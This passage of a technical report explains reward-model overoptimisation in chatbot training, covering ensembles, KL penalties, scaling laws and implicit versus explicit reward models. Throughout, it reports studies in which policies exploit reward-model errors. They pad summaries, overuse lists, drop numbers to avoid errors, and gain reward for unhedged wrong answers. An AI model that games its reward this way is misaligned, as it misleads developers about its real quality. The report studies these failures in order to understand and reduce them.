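| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

A developer looking at these accuracies would have little reason to choose one model in a group over another. The differences appeared when the researchers used the models for best-of-n sampling, in which a policy generates n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The next table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16. Two models picking at random would agree about 6% of the time.

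| Task and parameters | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpful dialogue, 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Models from different pretraining runs selected a different response more than half the time, and the 770-million-parameter models did the same. Some of this may be harmless, since several of the 16 responses could be about equally good. The scores other models give the selected response are more informative. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, the average response scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 from the model that selected it, 2.63 from models in the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models in other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain over the average response disappeared when models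 from other runs did the scoring.

The gap between the picker's score and the other runs' scores grew from 0.15 at best-of-2 to 0.53 at best-of-64. But at both settings, the gain in the other runs' scores was about 76% of the gain in the picker's score, so harder selection still produced summaries that the other runs scored higher.

Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from the reference policy than best-of-n does. As training proceeded, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's summaries. Agreement fell most when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak, and it was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run.

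These were small models, and the base models that developers now choose between differ in much more than a seed. An earlier study compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) built on this comparison by studying ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. It found the same split across many prompts and words, and traced it to the word probabilities of the pretrained models. The split persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, so the base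 model helps determine the scores that the preference data leave open.

### What averaging fixed

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined reward models in groups of five, drawn either from one pretraining run or from five different runs. They judged the results with a larger T5 reward model, which had 11 billion parameters. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, the best of 64 responses beat the reference policy's response on 85.3% of prompts when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% with five models from one pretraining run, and 90.0% with five from different runs. Averaging the five scores worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

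The benefit was much larger in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the judge's average score on the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, at progressively weaker penalties on KL divergence from the reference policy.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five from one pretraining run, mean | Five from different runs, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
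| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model and the weakest penalty, performance rose and then fell below its starting level. Using five reward models from different runs delayed the decline and made it much smaller, but didn't prevent it.

The T5 judge was trained on the same preferences as the models it judged, so it could have made some of the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't trained on those preferences, to compare responses. Its comparisons also showed that ensembles helped, but they showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's evaluations had.

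The policies also developed behaviours that no ensemble prevented. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. When policies were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contain an error. In every case the individual members of the ensemble produced the same kind of change, so averaging them did not cancel it out.

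### How optimisation magnifies a small error

The formula that predicted the robot's wrong-drawer failures also explains how reward models with good test scores can produce such different policies. Reinforcement learning for chatbots usually maximises the same quantity, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For the responses to one prompt, this is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

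At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. Moving a small amount δ from response z to response y changes the expected reward by δ[r(y) − r(z)]. It changes the penalty by βδ times the difference between log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and log[π(z)/π_ref(z)]. At the optimum these two changes balance, so r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

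π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the constant that preference fitting leaves open is harmless here too.

Because of the exponential, an error in a response's score multiplies its probability relative to correctly scored responses. At β = 1, overrating a response by 5 points makes this ratio 148 times what it should be.

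Suppose the reference policy writes odd responses with a total probability of 0.001. The proxy reward gives them 5 and the true reward gives them −5. Every other response scores 0 on both. The mean absolute error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and only about 1 in 500 random pairs of responses contains an odd one, so the problem would hardly show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

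| β | exp(5/β) | Probability of odd responses | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | – | 0.1% | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 1.2% | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 148 | 12.9% | 0.65 | −0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 4.78 | −4.78 | 6.43 |

In the last row, the policy makes odd responses about 957 times as likely as before. That is its coverage ratio, so the coverage bound limits the gap between proxy and true reward to 957 × 0.01 = 9.57. The actual gap is 4.78 − (−4.78), or about 9.57. The bound is exact here because the proxy's entire error falls on the responses whose probability rose the most.

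*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in a simplified neural network. Lowering β lets the policy concentrate on better responses, but it also makes errors where the reward is high more harmful, so only some values of β are safe for a given amount of learning.

In the table, true reward falls from the start, whereas developers usually see it rise first. A small change to the example adds that rise. If 10% of responses are good, with a reward of 1 on both scales, and the probability of odd responses is cut to 0.0001, true reward starts at about 0.10, rises to 0.17 near β = 1.2, and then falls to −2.67 at β = 0.5. Good responses are common and gain probability early. Odd responses are rare, but their exponent is five times as large, so their probability eventually overtakes that of the good ones.

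Differentiating the formula shows that, as 1/β increases, true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and true rewards on the current policy's responses. True reward therefore peaks where this covariance falls to zero. Measuring the covariance on the reference policy's responses gives only the initial slope, so it can't locate the peak.

### Measuring the rise and fall

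The standard curves for this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true reward with human labellers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold rewards, as the true reward. They generated 100,000 comparisons by marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

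It rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

with different coefficients a and b for each method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b, and the whole gain is gone by d = a/b. Halving b therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it.

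Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

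Random noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the gain that is real is

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

This share is the same however hard one selects, so gold reward climbs more slowly than the proxy but never drops. The best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues fit this pattern, since about 76% of the gain survives at every n. Gold reward can fall only if its relation to the proxy changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy can learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then lengthen its answers past the point where that is true.

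Their set-up measures only how far the proxy departs from the labels. It leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, which can arise when a labeller picks an answer that merely looks right.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't find a clean rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) gives one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

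Their theory treats optimisation as picking one response from a large pool. Each response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable as answers. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Under these assumptions, any policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

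The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the gain. The KL bound starts from a reference policy that chooses without regard to reward, so its reward is normally distributed. For a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is K nats, a general inequality limits the gain in average reward to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

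The data ceiling exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the new prompt on average. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields an average reward. At best, a policy would have the exact rewards of the 2pM suitable compared responses and choose the response with the highest. The expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

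Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can nearly reach this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy can then favour the top-ranked responses as much as its KL budget allows. This comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when the budgets are large. Random labelling errors change the constants at finite budgets but not the form of the law.

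The experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The researchers increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy produced.

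For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from √(log M) wasn't statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. When noise flipped a third of the labels, the fits remained good, though log M was marginally ahead for the smallest proxy. The evidence is therefore strong that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker on the exact curve. The fit held even though gold rewards were visibly skewed for the four prompts the researchers inspected, contrary to the theory's assumption.

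If p is 1 and the law holds exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only 40%. Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power and increasing the KL budget to match.

The law also suggests optimising until K is near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one has no more information to use. With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget is 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 8.0 nats if p is 0.01. p is a rough stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and it is hard to measure. But whatever p is, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

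The theorem predicts that gold reward will plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response gets the average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. For such a proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected gold reward under every policy. Missing data therefore limits the gain, but optimising past the limit is wasteful but harmless. A neural network instead extrapolates to unfamiliar text and scores some of it well above average, and this extrapolation causes the fall.

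### Gaps in the data and mistakes in common

Whether averaging can repair those extrapolated scores depends on how much the errors have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their mean has an error variance of

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Five models with uncorrelated errors cut the variance to 20% of its original size. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models cut it only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

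In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement among the reward models in an ensemble can't show that their scores are correct. Suppose all five models in an ensemble give lists 2 extra points. Lists may really be 2 points better, or they may be no better and all five models are wrong by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a checkable answer.

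The habits that survived ensembling seem to have had at least two causes. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels show no overall preference for them. The reward models apparently all extrapolated in the same way where the data gave no guidance. More comparisons could correct that, but only if they included responses with many more lists than the original policy wrote. By contrast, people did prefer slightly longer summaries, and the models extended that preference far beyond the lengths in the data. If labellers favour length for its own sake, more labels from the same people will reinforce the error.

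Reward models newer than those of 2023 still share errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a current leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. In an ensemble of these five, nearly all the members would penalise honest doubt.

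Developers can change a shared error once they know about it, but they may overcorrect, as some did with length. The oldest of the five models still favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, favoured short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced both the length and hedging biases by finding a direction in the network's internal activity that tracked each feature and subtracting it. This didn't work well for flattery of the user.

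### What a KL limit can do

The usual defence is to limit KL divergence from the reference policy, which gives some protection against rare errors. In the worked example, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference loses only 0.06 of true reward. In general, the amount of protection depends on how extreme the errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the limit can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare.

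Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t², so a score above 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. Scores above 1,000 average 2,000, so a policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand adds about 2 points to its expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.006 nats. As the threshold grows, the divergence needed for the same gain tends to zero. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, making scores above 1,000 that common would require a divergence of about 0.99 nats. Under heavy tails, a policy can therefore get a huge proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and doing no better than it in true reward.

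Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them on text written by a language model. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true reward, provided true reward has no upper limit. But independence probably fails in practice, since the error in an overrated list depends on what the list contains.

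A KL limit does very little against errors that are both shared and common. Suppose the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, as in the preference data. Raising that to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats. Best-of-16 sampling can use up to 1.84 nats, and the limits that Aouad and colleagues recommend for large data sets are several times higher. A limit tight enough to prevent the increase in lists would also prevent most of the improvement the developer wanted. The same applies to the robot that opened the wrong drawer, which was already making that mistake in 14% of its attempts.

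Experimental results are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller divergence but earned no more gold reward there than it would have without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Ensembles in the 2023 study did improve the reward at a given divergence, because they changed the scores themselves.

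Replacing KL divergence with a chi-squared penalty, as Huang and colleagues do, can limit the damage from rare responses more firmly. The chi-squared penalty grows with the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm. If the penalty is β/2 times the average ratio under the new policy, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a linear function of reward instead of an exponential one. In the worked example, odd responses would then have probabilities of about 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.1% at β = 2, 1 and 0.5, compared with 1.2%, 12.9% and 95.7% under the KL penalty. The two penalties use different scales, so equal values of β don't make them equally strict, but the probability of odd responses rises much more slowly under chi-squared as β falls. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n eventually fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled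 off. The penalty still doesn't distinguish rare bad responses from rare brilliant ones, and it does little about common errors.

Collecting new comparisons of the optimised policy's own responses addresses the gap directly. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward. They assume, without testing it, that the coefficients stay the same in every round.

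Collecting those labels is expensive, and some methods update the reward model without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activity into the reward model and retrain a small part of the reward model at every step. Their method raised win rates on a standard chatbot benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. But each new training pair contains the responses the reward model already scores highest and lowest, with the highest marked as preferred. If the top-scoring response is a list that people would dislike, the update pushes its score further above the others.

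## One set of preferences, two reward models: scoring tokens and scoring the whole response

The reward models in the previous section take a finished response and return one number. A language model can also serve as a reward model with nothing added, because the probabilities it gives to responses define a score. Developers can build both kinds from the same language model and train them on the same comparisons with the same objective. If the two then fit the data equally well but rank new responses differently, the difference must come from how each one turns text into a score.

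### Two ways to turn text into a score

At each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. An *explicit reward model* takes the representation h(x, y) at the end of prompt x and response y and multiplies it by a list of learned weights u:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An *implicit reward model* compares the trained language model π with the reference model π_ref that it started from:

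r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

A response scores above zero if training made it more likely and below zero if training made it less likely.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They start from the best policy under a KL penalty, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, and solve for the reward, which gives the log ratio above plus β log Z. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the log ratio into the standard model of comparisons therefore gives a training objective that contains only the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model until its probability ratios account for people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

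Rafailov and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that this form can represent any reward, because some policy has log ratios that equal that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution over responses, but a real network can represent only some of these distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express.

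### A score for every token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

r(x, y) = Σ β log[π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the three tokens of a response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 under the reference model, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 under the trained model. With β = 1, the tokens score 0, 1.39 and −0.29, for a total of 1.10. Scoring the whole response gives the same total, since its probability tripled from 0.04 to 0.12 and log 3 is 1.10.

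Each term depends only on the chosen token and the text before it. The implicit reward is therefore a sum of action-scored signals, while the explicit reward is outcome-scored because it depends on the finished response. The labels "action-scored" and "outcome-scored" are this report's interpretation, but the sum is well known. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses it to measure how far each token departs from the reference model, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that use the terms as rewards for single tokens in reinforcement learning.

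Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what the terms mean when the policy is optimal. If s is the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added, then

β log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

This is the corridor's advantage formula with a discount factor of 1, except that the values V* include the KL penalty. As in the corridor, the shaping lowers every total from the same start by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

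The researchers illustrate this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere, although people had compared only whole summaries. This is one example the researchers chose, so it shows that token scores can locate an error but not how often they do.

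In text, the state is everything written so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it, whereas the agent in the corridor can reach a cell by several routes. Any set of scores for individual tokens can therefore be rewritten as a score for the finished text. The two kinds of reward model can express the same preferences, and the practical difference is how they extrapolate.

### An early comparison

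Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, built implicit and explicit reward models from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference data sets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that set and on five other sets. The two kinds fit the training data about equally well. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs and in over 90% of those on other data sets. Across the five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

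A small difference in accuracy can still affect the final policy. The researchers ran DPO in rounds, using a reward model to label the policy's new responses each time. Before these rounds, a 2-billion-parameter policy beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons. After two rounds, it won 13.9% with an explicit reward model as labeller and 11.1% with an implicit one.

Most of these tests changed the prompts and the responses together. Two smaller tests each changed only one or the other, and the implicit model did worse in both. But new responses can differ from old ones in wording, quality or subject, so the results didn't show what the implicit models were getting wrong.

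### New wording and new subjects

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of changes in wording and in subject separately. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences about general chat, and each model was trained with three random seeds. Average accuracy on the training pairs was above 99.3%.

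They changed the wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase both responses in each held-out pair or translate them into French or Spanish. They changed the subject by using two sets of mathematics pairs and one set of programming pairs. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
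| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Programming (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit model was more accurate on the paraphrased pairs in all 18 matched comparisons. It averaged 66.5% across the three paraphrased sets, compared with 60.2% for the implicit model. When the subject changed, the implicit model was more accurate, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit model.

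However, rewording did not widen the gap. From held-out to reworded chat, the explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit models lost only 4.4, because the implicit models were already far behind. Razin and colleagues argue that held-out chat already changes the wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but it makes the chat results a weak test of wording alone.

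A second experiment gives clearer evidence. After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored about 97% on held-out pairs. On the RewardBench mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in a different form, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The two data sets come from different sources, so they may differ in more than wording. On chat pairs, both kinds scored slightly below 50%, so neither was useful there. On programming pairs, the implicit models again did better, scoring 74.0% to the explicit models' 60.4%.

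These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues focused on chat, summaries and following instructions, so their results would not show an advantage on mathematics or programming. They trained on their data only once or twice, whereas Razin and colleagues trained on a small sample five times. This difference in training may explain why only the later study found a large gap on held-out chat.

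The nearest evidence from 2026 is *RMGAP*, which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences but is not a direct replication. An implicit reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 averaged 55.4, compared with 61.9 for InternLM2-7B-Reward, an explicit model of similar size. This is consistent with a general advantage for explicit models, but the two were built from different language models, so the gap may have another cause.

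### How one response can rise without its paraphrase

Razin and colleagues explain the results by working out how one training step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the score of some other response. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h is the other response's representation and h⁺ and h⁻ belong to the training pair. The score rises if the other response is represented more like the preferred response than like the rejected one. Pretrained models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase usually moves with the original.

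An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and a labeller prefers "yes" to "no". The reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.4, and "sure" and "never" 0.2 each. Training raises the weight on "yes" and lowers the weight on "no" by the same factor. If that factor is 2, their probabilities become 0.4 and 0.2. These still add up to 0.6, so "sure" and "never" stay at 0.2 each.

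Suppose the explicit model represents "yes" as 1, "sure" as 0.9, "never" as −0.9 and "no" as −1, and its learned weight is 0.69. For the implicit model, let β = 1.

| Answer | In the comparison? | Explicit score | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| No | Rejected | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Sure | Absent | 0.62 | 0 |
| Never | Absent | −0.62 | 0 |

Both models predict an 80% chance that the labeller picks "yes" over "no", so the comparison can't distinguish them. But only the explicit model ranks "sure" above "never". More training on the same pair would change the probabilities of "sure" and "never" by the same factor, so their implicit scores would stay equal.

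Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed representations. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens is exactly 50% throughout training, even when it fits the training pairs perfectly. The explicit model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

With longer responses, a paraphrase can even become less likely. Each token in the preferred response affects each token in the new one, and the strength of the effect depends on how similar their contexts are and on a coefficient ρ. If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive. If they differ, ρ is the overlap between the two next-token distributions, minus the probability of each token in the other's context. For example, if both contexts give "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.5 each, ρ is 0.5 when the tokens match and −0.5 when they don't.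 Synonyms can fill the same position, so making one more likely takes probability from the other.

The researchers tested this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses and four disagreeing ones, trained reward models to score agreement higher, and then tested them on rephrased responses. The explicit models ranked every rephrased pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, nearly always scoring the disagreeing response higher.

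One reason may be the wording of the phrases. Two of the rejected responses began with "My judgement", and the rephrased agreeing responses began with "My response". An implicit model that had made "My" less likely as an opening word would score the new agreeing responses lower for that word alone. This fits the token-based explanation, but it also means that the 2% figure may depend heavily on a few phrases.

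Although training also changed the hidden representations in the experiments, the results on wording still matched the analysis. The analysis doesn't explain why implicit models did better on programming and on one set of mathematics pairs, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

### Do implicit models fail because they must learn to write?

Another proposed explanation is that an implicit model has to learn a harder task. Raising a response's score means raising its probability, so it seems the model would have to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them, which is much harder for many problems.

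Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. Suppose the reward model has to score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. It can do so by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β) and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. If δ/β = 5, each correct response becomes at most about 148 times as likely. So if the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one but write a correct answer only about once in seven million attempts.

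They also tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. The researchers trained reward models based on Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points. On 200 new networks, the implicit models were 99.3% accurate at telling valid cycles from invalid ones, and the explicit models were 98.0% accurate. But when asked to generate a cycle, the implicit models did not produce a valid one for any training or test network.

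Two other differences between the constructions did not explain the gap either. An implicit score subtracts the reference model's log probability and uses the representations at every token, while an explicit score normally uses only the last token's representation. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average of all the representations and an implicit model without the reference term. Each behaved like the ordinary version of its kind.

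The averaged explicit model helps show whether the implicit model's weakness under new wording comes from scoring token choices or from scoring every token. Multiplying the average representation by u is the same as scoring each token's representation and averaging the scores, so the averaged model also scores every token. But it scores the text reached after each token, whereas the implicit model scores each token by the probability of choosing it. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the choice itself. This evidence is limited because the researchers ran the test on only one language model.

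Results from a third type of reward model support the same conclusion. Its reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. This is also a token probability, but it judges the whole response. This reward model's accuracy was close to the explicit model's, at 66.6% on reworded chat and 61.6% on new subjects.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

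Accuracy at ranking other models' responses doesn't determine how well a policy writes. In the original DPO experiments, policies trained on Reddit summaries then summarised news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The study left open whether DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, would suffer from overoptimisation.

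In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalise wrongly ordered pairs by different formulas. They tried seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

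For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Policies with the weakest KL constraints often did best after seeing a quarter of the data. The smallest models declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, though a parabola in the square root of KL divergence fit about equally well.

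The researchers trace the problem to responses that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and two labellers disagree about which of those two is better. Any policy that also gives those two equal probability then optimizes DPO's objective. That includes a policy that gives them 50% each and one that gives them 5% each and puts 90% on the third response.

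With a separate reward model, an inflated score for the third response does no harm until someone optimises a policy against that model. In DPO, the score and the probability come from the same network, so if training happens to inflate the score of an unseen response, the policy already generates that response more often.

DPO also tends to move probability away from familiar responses. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out, the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is

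−β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is never positive, and it is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO. In that case, even the preferred responses should become less likely on average, and the lost probability has to go to other text. This need not be harmful, since win rates at first improved as these probabilities fell. But in a small artificial environment with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

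The decline is hard to predict from the implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relation to the policy's win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related across model sizes but unrelated within a size. So the accuracy gaps that Razin and colleagues measured can't be converted directly into differences in the quality of a DPO policy's writing.

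Length accounted for part of what the policies learned. It predicted the implicit reward better in smaller models and under tighter KL limits, which suggests a model with less capacity to change relies more on simple features. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not stop the decline.

A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes another form of the problem, in which DPO policies far from the reference model concentrate on a narrow set of safe but unhelpful responses. Both outcomes are possible because comparisons constrain only the relative scores of the responses in each pair, so the network's inductive bias determines where the remaining probability goes.

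## Scoring steps and scoring answers in mathematical reasoning

The reward models in the previous section learned from comparisons of whole responses. In mathematics, developers can instead mark only the final answer as right or wrong (outcome supervision) or mark each step of the working (process supervision).

An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers and gives a whole solution one score. A process reward model gives a score to every step. To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being correct, their product is 82%. If one falls to 30%, the product falls to 25%.

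### What a step score measures

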